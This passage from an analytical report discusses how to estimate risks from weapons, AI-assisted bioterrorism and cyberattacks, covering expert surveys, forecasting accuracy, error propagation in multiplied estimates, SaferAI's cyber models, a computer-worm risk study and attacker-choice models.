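Selection bias can be hard to notice. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country had yet resisted making atomic weapons once it was physically able to. Beaton and Maddox estimated that Canada had been able to since 1957, yet it had not made any. A country reveals that it has built a bomb by testing it, but usually doesn't announce a decision not to build one, so a list compiled from memory will include too many countries that built bombs. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts and policymakers came to share a view of nuclear history, which he calls the "proliferation paradigm", that limited the changes they could imagine.

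The Barcelona figures show the same problem. The raids of March 1938 caused about 71 casualties per ton of bombs, while the others caused about 14, if the reports are consistent. British officials based their multiplier on the worst raids, which attracted attention first.

Selection also affects the four cases here. In all of them, people overestimated how much an attacker could do or how many attackers there would be, but that doesn't justify discounting every warning. A danger that nobody imagined leaves no estimate to compare with the outcome, which is why O'Hanlon's admission about cyberattacks is valuable. Warnings that came true are also less memorable than the ones that look foolish afterwards.

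### Combining several classes

An analyst who cannot tell which reference class is right can use more than one. Suppose an official in the summer of 1939 had the London raids (1,088 casualties from 21 tons) and the full Barcelona record (about 12,560 casualties from 730 tons). The simplest method is to average the two rates, 52 and 17, which gives about 35 casualties per ton. Another is to pool the raids:

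pooled rate = (casualties in London + casualties in Barcelona) ÷ (tons on London + tons on Barcelona)

This gives about 18, which is very close to the actual figure. Pooling gives Barcelona nearly all the weight because it had 35 times the tonnage. That makes sense if the two cities were similar and their rates differed mostly by luck, such as the hit on the printing works. If London was more vulnerable for some lasting reason, such as its density, a larger sample from Barcelona would not correct for that, and the official would have been right to give London more weight. The data don't show which is true, so the official has to explain the choice.

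It may be better to keep the classes separate. If the official thought each was equally likely to be right, 36,000 tons of bombs would mean either about 620,000 casualties or about 1.9 million. Neither record supports the average of about 1.25 million. The government could provide hospital beds for the lower number and plan to convert schools if the first raids pointed to the higher one. Barely a week of heavy bombing might have been enough to show which number was closer.

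Different parameters can also have different reference classes. Righetti used murder-suicides by pilots as evidence about intent and robberies as evidence about getting past the police. This approach is more promising than looking for a single past event that resembles the whole attack. The analyst should choose the classes before calculating what they imply, and preferably ask somebody with the opposite view to suggest one. Otherwise it is too easy to stop looking for classes when the answer seems right.

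Statistical models can automate the weighting, but someone still has to choose what goes into them. *Forecasting nuclear proliferation/Simulating nuclear proliferation* combines several models of how often countries have acquired nuclear weapons and projects them over a future period as long as the historical record. With two simple models, the median forecast is 7.2 new nuclear states. Adding three more models that allow the trend to curve reduces the median to 5.4, with an 80% range from 0 to 15.

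## How accurate are experts' estimates?

Records and experiments leave gaps that somebody has to fill by judgement, as Righetti did when he chose the probability that a released virus would cause an epidemic. Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting such judgements as numbers. The organisers choose a panel, word the questions, ask for estimates, preferably with ranges, sometimes let the panel see each other's answers, and combine the results. They can score the estimates later if the outcome becomes known. In the few cases where that has happened, experts have made both large overestimates and large underestimates.

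### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, Senator Richard Lugar, chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in national security and weapons proliferation. He published the answers of the 85 who replied as *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005).

| Type of attack | Within 5 years: median | Within 5 years: mean | Within 10 years: median | Within 10 years: mean |
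|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10% | 16.4% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Biological | 10% | 19.7% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Chemical | 15% | 20.1% | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological ("dirty bomb") | 25% | 27.1% | 40% | 39.8% |

Individual estimates varied widely around these averages. Of the 79 people who estimated the risk of a biological attack within ten years, three put it below 4% and four put it at 97% or more.

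Some of the spread may come from the wording. Lugar asked about "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" without saying how many deaths he meant. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and two experts with identical views of the threat could give different answers if only one of them would count such an attack. The nuclear question was clearer because it covered any attack involving a nuclear explosion anywhere in the world. Even so, a 2005 paper by Pinker, included in a list of citations compiled by the research laboratory Johns Hopkins APL (2024), misreports the scope by giving 29.2% as the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States.

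The chemical medians are odd, because a 15% risk over five years and a 15% risk over ten would leave no added risk in the second five. The two medians need not come from the same person, so perhaps no expert believed this. An organiser could have checked by showing each expert what their two answers implied.

Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) re-analysed the survey in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* and noticed that answers bunched around 50%. On nuclear attack within ten years, 16% of the experts answered between 50% and 59%, compared with about 1% in each of the neighbouring bands. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. Eleven experts gave an answer in that band for biological attack, but leaving them all out would lower the mean only from 32.6% to about 30%. Such answers distort the mean much more for rarer events. If 49 members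 of a 50-person panel think a risk is about 0.3%, a single answer of 50% from the remaining member adds about one percentage point to the mean.

Organisers often report the median for this reason, but the median can understate expected harm. Suppose nine experts say 0.1% and one says 10%. The median is 0.1% and the mean is about 1.1%. A government that thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should use the mean to calculate expected harm, because there is a one in ten chance that the risk is 10%. The median would understate the risk elevenfold. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten answers multiplied together, is a compromise at about 0.16%. The choice depends on how seriously the government takes the one expert who disagrees, so a report should at least show that expert's answer.

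Lugar also suggested that the combined risk of any of the four attacks was as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. Booker and colleagues could not work out where these figures came from. They may have come from compounding the medians as though the risks were independent, which gives 48% and 67%, although Lugar had just warned that this method doesn't work because the risks are not independent.

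### Anonymous rounds

Lugar asked his questions only once, but experts in a Delphi study answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. They stay anonymous, so a famous member has less influence and people can change their minds without embarrassment.

*Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) reports a two-round Delphi study of 59 American experts in fields from biology to counterterrorism. The experts did not reach a consensus in the second round. In *Assessing the Biological Threat* (2015), a talk to diplomats in Geneva, Boddie reported "large disagreement" about the threat. The chart of the experts' estimates of the chance that intelligence agencies would give a usable warning of an attack ran from 5% to 75%.

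The panel did agree on some comparisons. It rated use by a state as significantly less likely than use by terrorists or other non-state groups. That helps in deciding whom to watch, but it doesn't give an attack rate. Experts can also agree on a claim that is too vague to use. Of the 59 experts, 51 said there was a "red line" that research on biological threats should not cross, but few of them said where it was.

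A second round cannot correct for a badly chosen panel. Lugar picked people whose opinions he respected, left out serving officials, and said the result was not a scientific poll. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence, and diverging threats* used referrals to recruit a Delphi panel in German-speaking countries. Referrals are a practical way to fill a small panel, but people tend to recommend colleagues who think like them. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* dismisses an earlier survey partly because its organisers had chosen people who were already worried about existential risks.

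### Scoring a forecast of something that did not happen

Booker and colleagues found that none of the attacks Lugar asked about had happened by 2024, and concluded that his experts had predicted poorly. That is too harsh, as the usual way of scoring such forecasts shows. The Brier score for a single forecast is

(p − x)²

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. An expert who gave a 20% chance of a biological attack within ten years scores 0.04, one who said 50% scores 0.25, and one who said 0% scores a perfect 0.

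But suppose the true chance was 20%. The expert who said 20% would score 0.04 in four cases out of five and 0.64 in the fifth, for an average of 0.16. The expert who said 0% would average 0.20. The 20% forecast is better on average but scores worse 80% of the time, so we cannot tell from a single decade which expert understood the risk.

Evidence about which risk estimate is more accurate accumulates slowly as years pass without an attack. In the calculation that Booker and colleagues use, the chance of three five-year periods without an attack is 86% if the risk in each period is 5%, and 42% if it is 25%. Fifteen years without an attack are therefore only about twice as likely under the lower estimate. The calculation also assumes that the experts expected the risk to stay the same after 2010, but Lugar did not ask them about this.

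Booker and colleagues think the panel might have done better if Lugar had asked for ranges. A range shows how sure an expert is, but nobody can check a range around the probability of a single event. If an expert says the risk is between 0% and 19% and no attack follows, the true risk could still have been 30%. Ranges are easier to check for quantities that somebody will later measure, such as the share of people who complete a task.

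### The virology test

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to connect the risk of an epidemic with things that researchers can measure sooner. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%.

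The panel then gave new estimates for 13 hypothetical AI test results. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI system could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Several other abilities led to similar increases. The experts also thought that safeguards could remove most of the extra risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, they put the risk at 1.25%, but only 0.4% if developers kept their models closed and hard to misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

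Most of the panel expected that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey, so the typical forecast was at least five years late.

This error doesn't mean that the panel would now put the risk at 1.5%. When the Institute later asked 77 people a similar question about 2028, the median was still 0.3%, although AI had passed the test by then. The two panels may have included different people, and some people on the second may not have known that AI had passed. An ability may also seem more alarming as a hypothetical than after a model has it and nothing terrible has followed. If so, conditional forecasts like these exaggerate how worried experts will be when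 the condition comes true.

### Forecasting the laboratory trial

The closest thing to a direct check on experts' estimates is a set of forecasts about Active Site's trial of novices in a laboratory. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) to predict the trial's results. The main question was what share of each group in the trial would complete all three core tasks.

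| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Chance could explain the forecast's miss for the internet group, but not for the AI group. If each novice in the internet group had a 12% chance of success, a group of 76 would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time. If each novice in the AI group had a 27% chance, four or fewer successes among 77 people would happen about once in a million trials. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, that would happen less than once in 200 trials.

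Superforecasters came closest to both success rates and virologists were furthest off, with biosecurity experts in between. One possible reason is that virologists find the tasks routine and have forgotten how hard they were to learn. But virologists seem to have been better at estimating the risk ratio, which measures the relative effect of AI. Their medians imply that AI would raise success by a third, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide, because the typical virologist may have expected a different ratio.

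Parry and colleagues are cautious about all these comparisons because the groups were small and none of the differences was statistically significant. To see how easily the order might change, they drew thousands of random samples from their data and found the same order in just over 75% of them. That order is therefore the best guess, but a second trial could easily reverse it.

Parry and colleagues also scored the forecasters' ranges, using a rule that rewards both accuracy and precision. One simple rule of this kind gives a 90% interval a penalty equal to its width, plus 20 times the distance by which it misses. If the result is 5.2%, a forecaster who said 5% to 30% gets a penalty of 25. One who said 10% to 20% gets 10 for width and 96 for the miss, a total of 106. A range of 0% to 100% would get 100, so a narrow range that misses can score worse than admitting ignorance.

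### How much the risk estimate moved

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. They estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

This small change may be reasonable, even after such a large surprise. The forecast was for 2028, when AI should be better than the models in the trial. Parry and colleagues also counted accidental releases as human-caused, and a novice's skill has little effect on accidents in professional laboratories. If half of the original 0.3% came from accidents and trained biologists, halving the risk from novices would lower the total only to about 0.23%.

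The forecasters treated the trial as relevant. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat in 2026 in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk was 0.7%. The estimate was 1.3% if 50% succeeded with AI and 0.3% if only 5% did, so a tenfold increase in novices' success raised the estimated risk about fourfold. This ratio is useful to anyone running another trial, though it describes forecasters' beliefs and has not been tested against a real epidemic.

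### Too low on tests, too high in the laboratory

Forecasters expected AI to pass the virology test much later than it did and to help novices much more than it did, so they did not consistently underestimate or overestimate AI. They seem to have overestimated how much of a model's knowledge a novice can use in a laboratory.

When someone estimates risk by combining a forecast of AI's abilities with a forecast of their practical effect, the errors in the two forecasts may partly cancel, so correcting only one can make the estimate worse. For example, if a government raised its estimate to 1.5% after learning that AI had passed the virology test, it would correct the panel's error about timing but keep any error about practical effect. The opposite mistake is to treat the disappointing trial as proof that progress has been slow.

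No group of forecasters was best at everything. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and specialists, and 38 of its shorter-term questions had answers by mid-2025. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters most of all. But superforecasters came closest on the laboratory trial. A tendency to expect little change would explain both results, because it makes forecasts more accurate when a new tool disappoints but leads forecasters to underestimate a technology that improves quickly.

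### From short questions to rare events

The same habit would usually score well on catastrophes, because they don't happen in most years, and the score would look just as good the year before one happened.

Ordinary scores barely differ between very small probabilities. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.01% gets almost exactly 0. The scores for forecasts of 30% and 40% would differ by 0.07, which is 700 times as much. A forecaster's record on short-term questions therefore depends mostly on events with a fair chance of happening, and is little evidence of whether the forecaster can tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance.

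*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen at 0.01%, while biorisk experts put it at 1%, a hundred times higher. Their estimates for a lesser catastrophe from such a pathogen were closer, at 0.8% and 3%. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions whose answers were known. Their records therefore give little reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk.

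Selecting forecasters by their accuracy on the laboratory trial didn't resolve the disagreement about outbreak risk either. In the first survey, the middle half of all forecasters gave estimates from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Parry and colleagues then looked at the 15 who had predicted the trial best, of whom ten were superforecasters and none were virologists. Their median was 0.18%, but the middle half still ranged from 0.01% to about 0.7%. They were selected on their answers to 12 questions, and general pessimism about novices could have led a forecaster to do well on many of them.

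### When forecasters agree

Estimates of the outbreak risk were much closer together in the second survey. Parry and colleagues attribute this to forecasters having seen both the trial's results and each other's predictions. The results gave people who had disagreed about novices good reason to move closer together. Seeing other people's predictions can also narrow the range without adding any evidence, because someone with an unusual estimate may lose confidence in it. Twelve people also dropped out, which could have narrowed the range if their views were extreme. To separate the effect of the results from that of the predictions, organisers could show the whole panel the results but only half of it the predictions.

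The panel agreed even more closely about a repeat of the trial in 2026. The median forecast was that 7% would succeed with AI, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77, only a result of exactly five successes falls within that range, and that would happen about 18% of the time even if the true success rate were 7%. The range shows how closely the forecasters agreed, and anyone who used it to predict the result would be far too confident.

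Lugar's question about how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons is a better test of agreement. He called the answers for five and ten years ahead "extremely consistent". North Korea, which first tested a nuclear device in 2006, is the only country that could count as a new nuclear-armed state.

| Period from 2005 | Median forecast | Where most answers fell | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
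| 5 years | 2 | 1 or 2 (65 of 83 experts) | 1 |
| 10 years | 4 | 2 to 5 (60 of 77) | 1 |
| 20 years | 6 | 4 to 10 (46 of 63) | 1 |

The experts forecast well five years ahead. They agreed almost as strongly about what would happen in ten years, but most of them were wrong. Of the 63 who forecast twenty years ahead, only three predicted fewer than two new nuclear states.

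## What happens to errors when the estimates are multiplied?

Expected annual harm is the product of four factors, so an error in any one of them throws the estimate off by the same proportion. If an expert overestimates the number of attackers by a factor of three, the estimated harm is also three times too high. Errors in different factors partly cancel if they are unrelated, but compound if they have a common cause.

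### Four uncertain factors

The earlier example assumed 2,000 capable people, one attempt a year for every 1,000 of them, a 5% chance of success per attempt and $10 billion of harm per success, which multiply to $1 billion a year. Suppose each of these four figures is a middle estimate, with a 90% interval from a tenth of the figure to ten times it, and that each follows a log-normal distribution, so the true value is as likely to be ten times higher than the middle estimate as ten times lower.

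If the four errors are independent, their ranges combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

range of the product = 10^√(r₁² + r₂² + r₃² + r₄²)

Each r is how far one factor's interval extends either way, in powers of ten. Here every r is 1, so the square root is 2 and the product has a 90% interval of a hundred times either way, from $10 million to $100 billion. An analyst who multiplied the four lowest values and then the four highest would get an interval of ten thousand times either way. That is far too wide if the errors are independent, because the chance that all four true values lie above their intervals is about six in a million.

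The mean of the product is much higher than its median. If the true harm is ten times the middle estimate, the analyst has missed $9 billion, but if it is a tenth of the estimate, the analyst has overstated it by only $0.9 billion. For a log-normal distribution,

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. For each factor σ is ln(10)/1.645, or about 1.4. The squares add up to 7.84 for the four factors together, so the mean is e^3.92, or about 50 times the median. The analyst's middle estimate is still $1 billion a year, but the expected harm is about $50 billion.

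Independence is a strong assumption because an analyst who overrates what AI can do will probably overestimate the number of capable attackers, their success rate and the damage they cause. The table shows what happens if the errors in every pair of factors have the same correlation.

| Correlation between errors | 90% interval of the product | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 18 times either way | 5 |
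| 0 | 100 times either way | 50 |
| 0.3 | 570 times either way | 1,700 |
| 1 | 10,000 times either way | 6.4 million |

The mean in the last row, $6.4 quadrillion a year, is absurd as an estimate of harm. But even a modest correlation of 0.3 multiplies the mean by more than 30, and analysts rarely have any data to estimate the correlation.

Small errors in many factors can produce a large error in their product, especially if they all go in the same direction. If an analyst overestimates each of ten factors by 10%, the product is about 2.6 times the true value. If the ten errors are random and unrelated, and each is typically 10%, the typical error in the product is only about 30%.

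Better data on one factor narrows the interval for the product only modestly. If a trial narrowed one of the four intervals from ten times either way to three times, the interval for the product would shrink from 100 times either way to about 63 times. Research is most useful on the factor with the widest interval.

### Median or mean?

A decision-maker comparing the harm with the cost of preventing it should use the mean. Suppose a defence costs $5 billion a year and would halve the harm. Judged by the median harm of $1 billion, it saves $0.5 billion and is not worth buying. Judged by the mean of $50 billion, it saves $25 billion. The defence pays for itself only if the harm is above $10 billion a year, which has about a one in five chance. It will probably cost more than it saves, but it is still worth buying because it would save so much if the harm were very large.

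The mean depends mostly on values that nobody has good evidence about. In this example, 88% of it comes from the most harmful 5% of possibilities. If the analyst decided that harm above $100 billion a year was impossible and treated all higher values as $100 billion, the mean would fall from $50 billion to about $11 billion. The defence would then save $5.6 billion, barely more than it costs.

The log-normal curve also allows success probabilities above 100%, which are impossible, but correcting this lowers the mean by only about a tenth, a much smaller effect than that of the limit on harm.

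I would therefore give the decision-maker the mean, the 90% interval, the chance that the harm exceeds the break-even point, and a second mean calculated with a lower ceiling. The median is useful only for describing a typical case.

### SaferAI's nine models of cyberattacks

The research organisation SaferAI has tried this kind of multiplication for AI-assisted cybercrime. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They chose realistic combinations of attacker, target and method, favoured those that were already common, and kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

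For each scenario, they first estimated a baseline in which attackers get no useful help from AI. They based it on case studies, police and industry data, and a specialist's review of each model. They used the same four factors as the formula for expected annual harm and measured harm in dollars. They split the chance of success into steps that must all succeed for the attack to work. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of 14 attackers' aims, such as getting into a network or moving around inside it.

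Next, the researchers linked the factors to two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to imagine an AI system that could do every task up to a certain level. The experts estimated how many attackers there would be, or how often a particular step would succeed, if attackers had that system.

Collecting these estimates takes a lot of work. The model of ransomware attacks on small companies has ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert gives up to 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. The nine answered separately, discussed their reasons in an online workshop, and answered again.

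Human experts estimated the effect of AI only in that scenario. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary specialists with different backgrounds, and asked one real specialist to look for implausible answers.

The last step was a Monte Carlo simulation, the same method of repeated random draws that Righetti used. Each draw took all its values from one expert. This is sensible because an expert who expects many attackers may also expect each attack to do more damage, and mixing one expert's high values with another's low ones would hide that connection. Drawing from one expert at a time does not help if all nine experts share a bias, or if one expert's errors on different factors have a common cause that is not reflected in the stated ranges.

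I think Murray and colleagues are too hopeful, in their companion paper on method, that simulations of this kind can support firm claims about total risk. A simulation carries the experts' stated uncertainty through to the total, so if their ranges are too narrow, or their estimates are wrongly treated as independent, the range for the total will be too narrow.

### What the nine models showed

With the best AI systems of autumn 2025, expected damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Amateur phishing had the largest increase. If an AI system could do all the benchmark tasks, the models implied considerably more damage still. No single factor explained the increases across all nine, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor.

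The experts who assessed ransomware attacks on small companies differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more about quantities as the benchmark tasks got harder. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly arithmetic, because a success rate of 50% can at most double, while one expert can predict twice as many attackers and another fifty times as many.

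The simulated experts had a similar difficulty. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%, but their quantity estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%. If three quantities are each 70% lower, their product is about 37 times smaller. It is therefore not surprising that the human experts' estimates of the increase in total damage were in some cases more than ten times as large as the simulated ones, though nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

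For the human experts, the mean of the total was above the 75th percentile. In a log-normal distribution, this happens when the 90% interval extends more than about a factor of nine above and below the median.

In the two remaining scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by leading states, expected damage fell when attackers got AI. The simulated experts' explanation was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues found that the arithmetic also contributed, because the simulated experts often replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowered the mean.

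The effect can be large. Suppose the baseline for each of four factors has a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.1 to 10. The mean of their product is then about 50. If a simulated expert raises every median to 1.5 but is nearly certain of each, the mean falls to about 5, so the estimated harm drops tenfold even though every best guess rose.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They think the models can still help with comparisons, such as deciding which threats deserve attention first. Such comparisons are reasonable where two scenarios have similar ranges and the same estimators, but the false decreases show that comparisons can also be wrong.

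### A model of computer worms

A simpler model makes such mistakes easier to spot. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, studied worms that destroy or scramble data. A worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another by itself. They estimate that in 2017 the WannaCry worm caused about $1 billion of damage and the NotPetya worm about $10 billion.

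Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to leading states, and use three factors for each class:

expected damage = capability × willingness × damage

Capability is the chance that attackers in the class could launch such a worm within the year, and willingness is the chance that at least one of them would do so if able. Capability times willingness gives p, the chance of an attack from that class. The chance of at least one attack from any class is then

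1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

This formula also assumes independence, but here the assumption can make the result too high rather than too low. If each of the five classes has a 20% chance of attacking, the formula gives a 67% chance of at least one attack. If a single technical obstacle either stops all five classes or stops none, the chance is only 20%.

The model covers only the first major attack in a year. Halstead and Righetti exclude later attacks because a first attack could inspire copycats or lead companies to improve their defences, and they could not tell which effect would be larger.

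They then asked how much the risk would rise if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers, working full time for three months, to develop the kind of software attack that powerful worms need. They assumed that anyone could download the AI system and that it had no safeguards. In the model, expected damage from the first attack rose by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Within each group of estimators, the 90% intervals for expected damage spanned a factor of 10 to 100.

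Halstead and Righetti also asked a small panel for the answer directly, without going through the factors. The table gives the median answers for 2026.

| | Experts, no further AI progress | Experts, with the new AI ability | Superforecasters, no further AI progress | Superforecasters, with the new AI ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage | About 12% | 41% | About 5% | 15% |
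| Expected damage from all such worms | $15 billion | $67 billion | $10 billion | $33 billion |

These figures assume AI has an ability that it lacked when the panel answered. Most answers date from summer 2025, before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which is much better at this kind of work than earlier models. Halstead and Righetti say they cannot rule out that an openly released model as capable as Mythos and without safeguards would meet their condition.

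The choice between median and mean also matters here. Halstead and Righetti assume that a major worm causes $1 billion to $150 billion in damage in one calculation and $10 billion to $100 billion in another. If both ranges are 90% intervals of log-normal distributions, the medians are about $12 billion and $32 billion, but both means are about $40 billion. Comparing only the medians would greatly overstate how much the two assumptions differ in expected damage.

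### Attackers and defenders respond to each other

The main objection to all these models is that they treat the factors as fixed. Attackers and defenders respond to each other, so a change in one factor changes the rest. If AI doubles the success rate of some fraud, a model with fixed factors predicts twice the damage. But the higher profit may attract twice as many attempts, which would make the damage four times as large, or banks may tighten their checks until the success rate returns to its original level.

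These responses create a correlation between attempts and success. When attackers adopt whatever works, attempts and success rise together, which widens the range of possible totals. When defenders spend more as attacks increase, success falls as attempts rise, which narrows the range, as in the earlier table's row with a correlation of −0.2.

Murray and colleagues left defenders' responses out of their nine models because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster. Halstead and Righetti think the advantage depends on timing. AI can help people write both attacks and fixes faster, but it does less to get users to install the fixes. Data from 2008 to 2014 suggest that it took about 100 days for half of users to install a fix. Halstead and Righetti think installation is faster now, and they expect new AI abilities to raise the risk of worms for between two weeks and three months. After that,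 AI could raise or lower the risk, because developers can use the same AI to remove flaws before they release software. A single success probability for a whole year would hide both the period of higher risk and any recovery after it.

The same problem arose in the first bioterrorism risk assessment by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), in 2006. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticised it for mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results, and for probability models far more detailed than the data could support. The reviewers' more basic complaint was that the assessment did not treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries who, unlike earthquakes, might target the most vulnerable places. DHS replied that it would adopt all the recommendations it judged "credible, substantiated and actionable".

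Gerald Brown and Tony Cox took the argument further in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). They argued that multiplying probabilities can mislead a defender even if its experts are unbiased and well calibrated, because attackers can look into their options before acting and may know things the experts do not.

Suppose there are ten possible targets and the defender's experts correctly believe that each has a 10% chance of containing a fatal weakness. If the attacker picks a target at random, the attack has a 10% chance of success. But if the attacker can inspect all ten and attack only a weak one, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. An estimate of 10% would then be more than six times too low, even though the experts were right about each target.

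Brown and Cox recommended choosing defences that work reasonably well under a range of assumptions about what attackers know. That is good advice for allocating a budget, but following it does not produce the missing estimate of expected harm.

### Asking for the total instead

If the factors affect each other so much, it may be better to ask experts for the total damage directly. An expert considering the whole problem can allow for banks tightening their checks or criminals rushing into a profitable line of business, even without a formula for these effects. A critic of the SaferAI models made this argument and added that agreement on narrow questions can be deceptive. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, the uncertainty is in how the organisers combined the steps, and the model doesn't show it.

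Jakub Kryś, who worked on the SaferAI models, replied that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about. When people answer a broad question, each may have a different scenario in mind, so the organisers cannot tell whether they disagree about the facts or are answering different questions. Breaking the total down also shows where the risk comes from. He cited older studies in which estimates improved when people broke a problem into parts.

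But he conceded that multiplying the answers together might cancel the gain from asking easier questions, and that the models treat the factors as independent. SaferAI would like to try both methods and use one to check the other, but so far it has lacked the time and money. The human estimates for a single scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

The worm study used both, and its results show the risk of relying on direct answers alone. Since 2009, worms that each caused at least $1 billion of damage have cost about $1 billion a year on average. The panel's direct estimates of expected damage without further AI progress were $10 billion and $15 billion. Halstead and Righetti find these estimates implausible and give more weight to their other methods.

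A likely reason is that an expert may give a tiny probability, such as 0.1%, to mean "almost impossible" without noticing how much it raises the mean. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance that worms would cause between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026. That chance alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected damage. Yet Halstead and Righetti's rough upper limit for a single worm is $150 billion, so even $1 trillion of damage would take seven worms at that limit in one year.

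Respondents were more consistent about the effect of AI. Their answers to both direct questions implied that the new ability would multiply the risk by three to five. This is somewhat reassuring about the ratio, although the same few people answered both questions. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters took part in that round, and not all of the experts completed it.

Given these results, I would ask each expert to estimate both the components and the overall figure, then show them the overall figure their components imply when multiplied. If the two overall figures differ tenfold, the expert can say whether the model left something out or one of the answers was careless.

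### Modelling the attacker's choice

Analysts use game-theoretic models to try to derive the responses instead of relying on an expert's intuition. In these models, each side chooses the action that serves it best given what it expects the other to do, and the solution is a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change.

Suppose a company has a refinery, whose loss would cost $100 million, and a warehouse, whose loss would cost $60 million. It has one security team, which can fully protect one site at a time. In the past, 80% of attackers chose the refinery. Under a model with fixed probabilities, the company should guard the refinery permanently and expect to lose an average of $12 million per attack, which is 20% of $60 million. But attackers who notice the guards will go to the warehouse every time, and each attack will cost $60 million.

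The company does better by varying unpredictably which site it guards each day. If the team guards the refinery on a share g of days, an attack on the refinery costs the company an average of 100 × (1 − g) million dollars, and an attack on the warehouse costs 60 × g million. The two are equal when g is 62.5%, and the average loss is then $37.5 million whichever site the attacker picks. This is three times the original prediction, but the company can rely on it without knowing which site the attacker prefers.

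The company must also know that the attacker cannot find out where the guards are on a given day, and that its list of sites is complete. If it had left an unguarded $200 million laboratory off the list, the $37.5 million figure would be meaningless. That figure is also a loss per attack, so estimating annual harm still requires the number of attacks, which depends on the same poorly known intent.

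Real attackers don't always find the best option, and attacker-choice models allow for that. A common version is

chance of choosing option i = e^(λuᵢ) ÷ (the sum of e^(λu) over all options)

where u is the value of an option to the attacker and λ measures how reliably the attacker picks the better one. If the company guards only the refinery, an attack there is worth nothing and an attack on the warehouse is worth 60, assuming that the attacker values damage in millions of dollars. With λ at 0, the attacker chooses at random and the average loss is $30 million. With λ at 0.02 it is about $46 million, and with λ at 0.05 about $57 million.

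To estimate λ, an analyst needs to observe many choices by attackers and have a good idea of what options they had and what they wanted. Banks and insurers may have this information for common fraud, but nobody has it for attempts to start an epidemic. A terrorist who wants publicity may also value a target quite differently than its owner does.

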